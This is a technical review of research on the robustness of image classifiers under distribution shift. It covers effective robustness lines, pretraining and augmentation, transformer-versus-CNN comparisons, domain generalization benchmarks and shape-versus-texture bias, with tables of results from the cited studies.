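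Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the Instagram images may include renditions, and they asked the makers of the dataset how common these were. They wrote that, without an answer, the result lies somewhere between showing what a network gains from a huge collection that contains renditions and showing what it gains from one that contains almost none. Only the second would show that a network can learn to recognise drawings from photographs alone.

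Basart and colleagues also write that pretraining had always improved performance in earlier research. If performance means effective robustness, the 2020 paper contains several counterexamples. All five BiT-M networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the lowest at −1.35. If performance means accuracy under shift, negative scores do not contradict the statement, because a pretrained network can improve on shifted images by less than the line predicts.

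### Separating the effects of scale

The models in Taori and colleagues' collection differ in size, data and training length all at once. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues separated these factors in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They pretrained networks on 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21K for 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They then adapted each network to ImageNet and tested it on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and other shifted sets, but not on ImageNet-R.

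Training a network much deeper and wider than ResNet-50 with the most data and for the longest time, rather than the least data and the shortest time, reduced its errors under shift by 20% to 30%. Using this large network instead of ResNet-50 reduced these errors by 5% to 20%. More data and longer training worked best together. With less than the full dataset, the large network was less accurate after the longest training than after a medium length, probably because it had begun to memorise its training images.

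ImageNet-21K looks more useful in these results than it did on renditions, but the measures differ. Djolonga and colleagues report the fall in errors without subtracting the fall that better ordinary accuracy would predict. They do say that scale improved accuracy under shift disproportionately, with only a marginal rise in ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that scale may help beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy, but a small rise in ordinary accuracy can accompany a large rise under shift even among standard models, as with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 on ImageNet-R.

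*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which the strength of each shift varies continuously, also found that larger models lose less accuracy. It then calculated the correlation between model size and accuracy under shift, controlling for ordinary accuracy, and found that better ordinary accuracy explained the larger models' advantage, while the number of parameters did not. This agrees with how Taori and colleagues treat larger models.

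Djolonga and colleagues also tested whether robustness measures add much information beyond ImageNet accuracy. They evaluated 39 models on 23 robustness measures and trained a simple classifier to predict which of 12 families a model came from. Adding robustness scores to ImageNet accuracy usually improved the predictions only a little. Tests that did not reuse ImageNet pictures were the most informative. The small improvement fits the strong trends that Taori and colleagues found, although 39 models are few for 12 families.

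### When the line is a fair baseline

Effective robustness is meaningful only if standard models follow a line. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training examples. They scaled the accuracies with the probit transform, which is similar to the logit. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996) and for satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984). Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

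The linear relationship did not hold on some other datasets. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. A line also fit poorly for tiny CIFAR-10 images with random noise added (R² = 0.44). For shifts like these, a model's distance from a fitted line would be a poor measure of its robustness.

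Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of why a line appears. Suppose the images of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier has a direction θ and assigns each point to a class by which side of a boundary it falls on. Its accuracy is

acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, move it a distance k in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The new accuracy is

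acc₂ = Φ((α θ·μ + k θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, so every classifier falls near the same line, with slope α/γ. The deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

This argument requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data containing information about Δ can break that condition, and the model may then rise above the line. For ImageNet-R, a training set that includes drawings would contain such information. Real images are much more complicated than two round clouds, so this gives a reason to expect the Instagram result but doesn't prove its cause.

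The same model may explain why random noise breaks the trend. The line depends on the shift preserving the shape of the clouds. Ordinary random noise alters that shape because it changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

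Miller and colleagues' experiments with pretraining gave mixed results, like those on ImageNet. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. They did not test this explanation.

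The trend can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. A line fitted to such models would slope downwards, so a model could gain effective robustness by improving on ordinary images while its accuracy under shift stayed the same.

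The ranking of models can also depend on the formula for effective robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, defines it as accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy. It notes that this ratio ranks models in the same order as distance from the line when their ordinary accuracy is equal, but the two rankings can differ when it is not. In a check added at the final review, later versions of some of its networks gained accuracy under shift, but more slowly than the line predicted.

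The two measures conflict on ImageNet-R. The ratio is 0.39 for ResNet-50, 0.42 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.44 for ResNet-152. By this measure, ResNet-152 is the most robust of the three, but its score from the two-point line is zero. One advantage of the ratio is that random guessing hardly changes it. The ResNet-50 that guesses on 19% of images still has a ratio of 0.39.

### Which test set counts as ordinary

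Ordinary accuracy is meant to measure how well a model does on images like those it was trained on. The ImageNet test set measures this for models trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when some of the models were trained on other images.

They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the ordinary test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group benefits when the ordinary test does not match its training data, because lower accuracy on that test lowers the predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy that the models must exceed to look robust.

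To avoid favouring either group, Shi and colleagues predict accuracy under shift from both ordinary test sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the prediction is

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b.

This method fits a plane instead of a line. It was applied to ImageNet models and to models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. The table shows how much the extra test set changes the results. R² is calculated over all 107 models, including some trained on a mixture of the two datasets.

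| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet only | R², both ordinary sets | Average ρ of LAION models, ImageNet only | Average ρ of LAION models, both ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.7 | −1.1 |

The second predictor improved the fit by more than the small amount that adding any predictor would. The plane also predicted the results of most models that Shi and colleagues had left out of the fit, though not perfectly. For a larger LAION model that they downloaded, the apparent advantage on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5.

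Shi and colleagues conclude that models trained on captioned images have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers, but this does not mean they are worse at recognising drawings. If LAION contains many renditions, so does a test set drawn from it, and controlling for accuracy on that test set removes the benefit of having trained on renditions. The adjusted score helps test whether a training method adds anything beyond its data. For someone who needs to classify drawings, however, the benefit it removes is a good reason to choose a model trained on LAION.

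The second test set's labels come from automatically matching captions to class names, so some are probably wrong, and the set covers only 408 of ImageNet's classes. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two ordinary sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, which is doubtful if one of the ordinary sets contains many drawings. The method requires access to the training data, so outside researchers cannot apply it to the Instagram networks.

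## Training many models under one protocol

Taori and colleagues compared networks that other groups had released, which differ in size, data and training at once. Several groups have instead trained or fine-tuned networks themselves under common rules, in some cases tens of thousands of them. Some compared the robustness of different architectures, while others compared many training methods on many datasets.

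### Transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses self-attention to let each patch use information from all the others. When Basart and colleagues added self-attention modules to ResNets, the modules did little to improve performance on renditions. Transformers are a stronger test of whether self-attention helps because it replaces convolution throughout the network.

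Early comparisons found transformers much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argue that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons typically used ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and a transformer with about 86 million, and the two also differed in training data, training length and augmentation. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, add that one study pretrained its transformers on ImageNet-21K but not its convolutional networks. A larger network, more data and heavier augmentation can each raise accuracy under distribution shift, and the transformers usually had these advantages.

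The training recipe can greatly affect how well a model withstands attacks. Bai and colleagues pasted small patches onto test images, with textures chosen to mislead the network. DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 47.7% of the images correctly, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, its accuracy rose to 49.1%, slightly above the transformer's.

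For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S (22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images (76.8% and 76.9%), but DeiT-S did much better on all three tests of shifted images. Its accuracy was 12.2% against 3.2% on ImageNet-A and 13.0% against 8.3% on stylized images, and its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 48.0 against 57.9. Bai and colleagues then searched for the training recipe that made ResNet-50 most robust, which improved its results on the same tests to 6.3%, 10.8% and 52.3. DeiT-S was still ahead, so they credited the transformer's architecture rather than the training recipe.

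That conclusion understates their own result. The better recipe closed more than half of the gap on ImageNet-C and on stylized images, and a third of it on ImageNet-A. The remaining gap on ImageNet-A is hard to interpret because its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. In a later comparison with 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S was only 1.6 points ahead of ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A, though ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters.

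In a follow-up, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), Wang, Bai and colleagues tested renditions and sketches, which Bai and colleagues had not done, and reached the opposite conclusion about architecture. They trained small networks that require similar amounts of computation, using the 300-epoch recipe designed for DeiT. They also rebuilt the ResNet in four ways, using filters that each process a single channel of the image data. The table includes the most successful of the four.

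| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 51.2 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 79.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 42.8 |
| Rebuilt ResNet | 79.7 | 42.9 | 30.8 | 47.9 |
| Rebuilt ResNet with three further changes | 79.2 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 81.7 | 45.1 | 34.5 | 42.2 |
| DeiT-B (larger transformer) | 81.8 | 44.7 | 32.0 | 37.9 |

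The transformers' advantage is mostly on digitally altered images. DeiT-S and DeiT-B both clearly beat the ordinary ResNets on ImageNet-C. DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 by 2.7 points on renditions and 1.4 on sketches, but its ordinary accuracy is also 1.4 points higher. Three of the four rebuilt ResNets matched or beat DeiT-S on both sets before any further changes. The larger ResNet-200 and DeiT-B have about the same ordinary accuracy, but ResNet-200 is slightly better on renditions and 2.5 points better on sketches.

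The three further changes borrow features of transformers other than self-attention:

- The first layer processes the image in separate 16-pixel patches. In one rebuilt ResNet, this alone raised accuracy on renditions from 41.3% to 44.8%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.
- Later filters cover a larger area, usually 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3.
- Each block has one activation layer and one normalization layer instead of three of each. In the rebuilt ResNet shown in the table, this alone raised accuracy on renditions from 42.9% to 47.2%.

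With all three changes, every rebuilt ResNet beat DeiT-S on renditions, sketches, stylized images and corruptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues used results on these same test sets to choose some details, such as which layers to keep, and this gave their networks an advantage over DeiT-S. But a lead of 6.8 points on renditions is probably too large to come from those choices alone. A network therefore doesn't need self-attention to be as robust as a transformer.

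Their ResNet-50 also helps show whether longer training explains the gain from DeepAugment and AugMix. After 300 epochs with strong but general-purpose augmentation, it recognised 39.2% of renditions, about 3 points more than Basart and colleagues' baseline. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix recognised 46.8%, so longer training probably explains only a small part of its improvement.

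### Comparing each network at its best

Pinto and colleagues chose to compare released networks, each trained with its own recipe, rather than match the recipes. Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its regularisation. Pinto and colleagues argue that these changes weaken the transformer and do little to help practitioners choose a network. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, BiT is a family of large ResNets, and ViT and Swin are transformers. The table gives accuracies measured with the image resizing and cropping recommended for each network.

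| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-21K pretraining | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | yes | 85.5 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 87 | yes | 84.8 | 59.8 | 45.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | yes | 77.9 | 43.1 | 18.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | yes | 86.3 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 | yes | 86.0 | 64.4 | 49.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | yes | 84.3 | 61.8 | 46.2 |
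| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | yes | 84.5 | 54.1 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | no | 83.7 | 51.7 | 38.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | no | 84.2 | 53.9 | 40.1 |
| Swin-B | 87 | no | 83.1 | 47.2 | 32.6 |

ConvNeXt is slightly more accurate than Swin at each size, but the differences within each family are much larger. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are both transformers with about the same number of parameters, yet Swin-B's accuracy on the renditions is 17 points higher, partly because ViT-B/16 is less accurate on ordinary images too. Pinto and colleagues also measured how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy and how well they detected unfamiliar images, and found no clear winner overall.

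Changing how images are prepared can affect accuracy as much as changing the network. When images were prepared with one standard procedure for all networks, BiT-R152x4's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 47.6% on renditions and from 84.5% to 78.2% on ordinary images. A comparison that used only the standard procedure would have greatly understated BiT's performance.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that self-attention makes a network use the whole image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph so that either half was enough to identify the class. After training, both transformers and convolutional networks relied mostly on the digit, which was easier to learn. Changing the photograph at random hardly affected any network's accuracy, but changing the digit reduced it to about the level of guessing.

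In the last three rows of the table, pretraining on ImageNet-21K is associated with gains on renditions of 10.7 points for ConvNeXt-B, 10.6 for ConvNeXt-L and 12.6 for Swin-B, while ordinary accuracy rises by only about 2 points. Basart and colleagues based their claim that pretraining hardly helps with renditions on a ResNet-50 that gained 1.1 points from the same dataset.

Some of those gains may reflect higher accuracy on ordinary images, so we compare networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. Three networks score between 84.2% and 84.5%: ConvNeXt-L without the extra pretraining, and BiT-R152x4 and ViT-L/16 with it. On renditions, BiT does no better than ConvNeXt-L, but ViT-L/16 does about 8 points better. Taori and colleagues similarly found that several ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K had effective robustness near or below zero. The benefit of the extra pretraining therefore seems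 to depend on the network's design or how it is trained, but this comparison cannot separate the two because the released networks differ in both.

### When the same stopping rule is not a fair comparison

Using one training rule for every method can create a difference that longer training would remove. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, published in August 2026, used 100 ImageNet classes to compare two ways of learning from a pretrained "teacher" transformer. Some student networks started from the teacher's weights and were then trained further on the task, which is called fine-tuning. Others started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on every other patch.

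The study measures effective robustness as the ratio of accuracy under shift to ordinary accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. Training stopped once ordinary accuracy levelled off. With this stopping rule, the students that copied attention maps trailed the fine-tuned ones by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points in three pairs of runs.

The rule had stopped the three copying students after 145, 220 and 290 of a planned 300 epochs, and the one that stopped earliest had the largest gap. When all three trained for the full 300 epochs, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, and on ImageNet-R the copying students were slightly ahead in every pair. Most of the apparent difference between the two methods had come from stopping the copying students too early.

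The study also altered the copied attention maps so that different patches attended to less similar parts of the image. This had no detectable effect on robustness, but with three runs per setting, the study could have missed an effect of a few points. ImageNet-R also includes only 19 of the 100 classes. The study did not test convolutional networks, but its result fits Wang, Bai and colleagues' finding that networks do not need self-attention to be robust.

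### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

Other groups used common protocols to compare training methods as well as architectures. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image x by a set of attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, such as an object's shape and colour, one of which is the label the network must predict. The probability of an image and its attributes can be written as

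p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ).

They assume that a shift changes the first factor, how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not the second, how images with those attributes look. Suppose the task is to recognise shapes. They tested three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation** means that two attributes go together in training but not in testing. If most training circles are red, the network may learn to use colour instead of shape.
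- **Low-data drift** means that some attribute values are rare in training but common in testing. The network might see only a handful of red shapes in training.
- **Unseen data shift** means that some values never occur in training, so the network meets red shapes for the first time in the test.

ImageNet-R does not quite fit this scheme. For an unseen data shift, Wiles and colleagues require the training set to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that the network can learn to ignore it. Training on both blue and green circles, for example, can teach a network to ignore colour. ImageNet provides little such training for style, because almost all of its images are photographs.

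The 19 methods were five architectures, four sets of hand-designed augmentations, one learned augmentation, five domain-generalization algorithms, two methods that adapt to the data, and two ways of learning general image features, including ImageNet pretraining. Each method was tuned by a search over its settings, with five runs per setting. No method was best everywhere. The learned augmentation did best under spurious correlation. It used CycleGAN, a network that can redraw an image with one attribute changed, such as turning a red circle blue. Pretraining did best under low-data drift. Pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation were the most consistent under unseen data shift.

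These rankings average over the datasets, four of which contain simple objects such as coloured shapes and toys. Pretraining greatly improved results on those four but did not reliably help on the two realistic datasets, Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different camera sites). Under unseen data shift, the best methods on Camelyon17 were augmentation and DANN, a domain-generalization algorithm. On iWildCam, the best were a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network.

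Wiles and colleagues attribute the mixed results for augmentation to whether an alteration imitates the attribute that changes between training and testing. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17. Basart and colleagues use the same idea in one of their explanations for why augmentation failed on French shop fronts. Wiles and colleagues tested AugMix without its penalty for inconsistent predictions, so their AugMix results may understate how well the full method works.

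### Plain training as a baseline

Domain-generalization algorithms are designed to handle distribution shifts. They usually train on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and encourage the network to learn features that work the same way across all of them. According to Wiles and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that none of the algorithms they tested did significantly better than carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training images.

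The two studies largely agree, although Wiles and colleagues present their results as more encouraging. The clear improvements over ordinary training came from pretraining and augmentation. The domain-generalization algorithms, especially DANN, helped in some cases but were rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation.

### Several shifts at once

Real images often combine several shifts. A camera in a new place may photograph an unfamiliar background and different proportions of each animal. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested Wiles and colleagues' three shifts alone and in every combination. They evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight datasets. They constructed the shifts in five of the datasets; the other three (iWildCam, Camelyon17 and a set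 of satellite images) already contained shifts.

Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. Spurious correlation was the hardest, and adding other shifts to it made almost no difference. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if they were designed for only one.

The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods, trained from either random weights or ImageNet-pretrained weights. IRM is a domain-generalization algorithm. The methods listed below the four architectures all use ResNet-18.

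| Method | Constructed shifts, random start (%) | Constructed shifts, pretrained (%) | Real-world datasets, random start (%) | Real-world datasets, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |
| AugMix | 69.0 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 68.1 |
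| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pretraining improved every method they trained, on both groups of datasets. Jeon and colleagues also conclude that hand-designed augmentation works best overall on both groups, but their figures only partly support this. On the real-world datasets, all four augmentations scored below plain ResNet-18 when training started from random weights. The three in the table scored about 2 points lower, roughly the size of the reported uncertainty, so those three may have made no difference. The fourth, standard ImageNet augmentation, scored 5 points lower, more than twice the uncertainty. With pretraining, the same augmentations added 5 to 9 points.

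The benefit of a larger network also depended on pretraining. Without pretraining, ResNet-101 did worse than ResNet-18 on both the real-world datasets and the constructed shifts. With pretraining, it was 6 points better on the real-world datasets but still slightly worse on the constructed shifts. Basart and colleagues tested larger models mostly on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Their finding that larger models often help may not hold for networks trained only on a much smaller dataset.

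### When ordinary accuracy stops being a guide

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied how accuracy under shift relates to ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine ImageNet-pretrained architectures, varying the augmentation, the number of training images and whether training changed the whole network or only its last layer. They formed 172 pairs from 36 datasets, using one dataset in each pair for training and ordinary testing and the other for testing under shift.

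They found four patterns:

- On some pairs, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also did better under shift, much as Taori and colleagues had found on ImageNet.
- On others, networks with nearly identical ordinary accuracy, often close to 100%, differed widely under shift. The ranking of the networks also seemed largely random from one pair to another.
- On some pairs, every network did very badly under shift.
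- On the rest, the two accuracies were almost unrelated.

Only the first pattern provides a useful line from which to measure effective robustness. Even so, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under shift better than any other single measure Wenzel and colleagues calculated from one dataset, and models with higher ordinary accuracy were never systematically less accurate under shift. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little information. Accuracy on another shifted dataset for the same task predicted accuracy under shift better than ordinary accuracy did.

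Corruption tests were more informative for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches and clip art, and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test the second kind of shift, from photographs to drawings, which is another reason to be cautious about using ImageNet-C as a substitute for them.

### How far these results revise the original finding

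In the larger studies, too, no method is best on every shift, but pretraining and augmentation help more often than Basart and colleagues' grid of pluses and minuses suggests. In Jeon and colleagues' study, pretraining raised average accuracy for every method, and most augmentations raised it further.

However, "pretraining" means different things in these studies. Basart and colleagues tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps a network recognise renditions when it already learns from all of ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining with starting from random weights, as did Jeon and colleagues, often on a much smaller or simpler dataset. A large gain over random weights is less surprising, and it does not show that more data would help an ImageNet classifier recognise drawings. Pinto and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on that question.

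The studies also use different standards for success. Wiles and colleagues, like Jeon and colleagues, count any rise in accuracy on the shifted images as success, without subtracting the gain that better accuracy on ordinary images would predict. By this more generous standard, pretraining and AugMix had already done well in Basart and colleagues' experiments. Jeon and colleagues found that augmentation helped even when the training and test images came from the same distribution, so some of its benefit under shift is probably a general improvement.

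Jeon and colleagues' finding that methods tend to help across shifts can be consistent with the idea that robustness is "multivariate". Their constructed shifts change how often attributes such as colour or size occur within the same dataset. Basart and colleagues compared more varied changes in appearance, using cartoons, blurry photographs and foreign shop fronts. A method could work for both rare and unseen colours and still fail on foreign shop fronts.

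None of the three multi-method studies tested ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. They also trained or fine-tuned most of their networks on the task before testing them under shift, whereas an ImageNet classifier is tested on ImageNet-R without such adaptation. Wenzel and colleagues draw the same distinction and limit their study to shifts that occur after fine-tuning. A network that recognises sketches well after fine-tuning on photographs of the same objects may have recognised them better or worse before it. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* cites work by Andreassen and colleagues (2022) in which pretrained models lost effective robustness as fine-tuning progressed, so testing only at the end could miss an advantage the original model had.

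Jeon and colleagues tested seven models without adaptation, including GPT-4o and other models that accept both images and text. These averaged 82.3% on the constructed shifts, about the same as a pretrained ResNet-18, but only 32.2% on the real-world datasets, about half of ResNet-18's score. Their results also depended on the wording of the question, a source of variation that fine-tuned classifiers do not have. On simple coloured shapes, one model's accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% across different wordings.

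## Whether less reliance on texture explains the gains

Accuracy figures show which methods help with renditions, but not why. Basart and colleagues took the gains from augmentation as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, because renditions change textures and augmentation often distorts textures. They suggested that both augmentation and larger models help by making networks rely less on texture.

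But augmentation also changes colours, edges and positions, and gives a network more varied pictures to learn from. A network could therefore improve on renditions while relying on texture as much as before. Basart and colleagues inferred the change in texture bias from the gains in accuracy rather than measuring it. Other researchers have since measured it with tests of which visual cues a network relies on.

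### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the usual measure of reliance on texture. They first tried removing texture, and found that networks recognised far fewer silhouettes and outline drawings than people did. But such pictures differ from the training photographs in many ways, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

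They therefore made images whose shape and texture came from different categories. They used style transfer to give a picture of one object, such as a cat, the texture of another, such as an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images across 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose a category.

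Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

A high shape bias does not by itself make a network good at recognising drawings. AlexNet's shape bias is almost twice ResNet-50's, but the network recognises only 10% to 12% of ImageNet-Sketch images, about half as many as ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also found similar results for ResNet-152 and the four main networks, which is evidence against the idea that larger models do better because they rely less on texture.

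Geirhos et al. created Stylized-ImageNet to make networks rely less on texture without changing their design. Every training image takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. To check that small patches of texture were no longer enough to identify the class, they used a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right class was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time when they trained and tested it on ordinary images, and 10.0% of the time when they trained and tested it on stylized ones.

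Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the texture bias must come largely from the training images rather than the network's design. The stylized network also handled most kinds of distortion better, which Geirhos and colleagues credited to its use of shape. But it did worse than the ordinary network on blurred images, even though blur removes fine texture and leaves the rough outline, which should favor a network that relies on shape. They suggest that the stylized network had come to depend on sharp edges, which are common in paintings.

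### More shape bias without more robustness

Stylizing a photograph makes its texture useless for classifying it, but also makes the training set more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps remove texture without adding a variety of styles.

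They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. Every network except the baseline trained first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images, along with their average accuracy on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
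|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Training on blended images gave the best accuracy, with only 22 shape answers. Weaker reliance on texture does not explain the differences in accuracy either, since the edge-map and blended-image networks gave almost the same number of texture answers but were 17 points apart in accuracy.

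Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works because it is strong augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. With 200 classes, a network trained on edge maps and then stylized photographs again gave more shape answers than one trained on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273, out of 880), but it was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%). They got similar results with ResNet-50 and two other designs.

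Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks learn more about shape than they use. They froze the filters of a network trained on photographs, then used stylized images to adjust only the numbers that scale and shift its intermediate values. Its shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that less reliance on texture explains robustness to corruptions, but they did not include renditions. The closest test used edge maps of the ordinary test images. The network trained only on photographs classified 18.5% of them correctly, while the one trained on stylized photographs classified 48.6% correctly, although its training included no edge maps. Disrupting texture in training can therefore greatly improve recognition of pictures that have no texture. However, this improvement could come from the added variety of the stylized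 images rather than from less reliance on texture.

### Shape bias and renditions in 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. None were trained on data from outside ImageNet. They prepared the test images the same way for every network. The table shows some of their results.

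| Training method | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21 | 76.2 | 36.2 |
| AugMix | 30 | 77.5 | 41.0 |
| DeepAugment | 39 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 46.8 |
| NoisyMix (another augmentation method) | 32 | 77.1 | 45.8 |
| Training on noisy images | 51 | 67.2 | 36.6 |
| Stylized images only | 81 | 60.2 | 40.2 |
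| PyTorch's updated recipe | 17 | 80.3 | 41.6 |

These figures include the measurement missing from Basart and colleagues' study, and it agrees with their prediction. AugMix and DeepAugment each raise shape bias, and combining them raises it most. Accuracy on renditions rises in the same order.

The pattern extends to other augmentation methods. The published results for 12 augmentation networks give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-R. Excluding the network trained on noisy images raises the correlation above 0.9. Excluding a network after seeing its result favours the hypothesis, but this network's ordinary accuracy is 9 points below the baseline's, which probably also lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-R.

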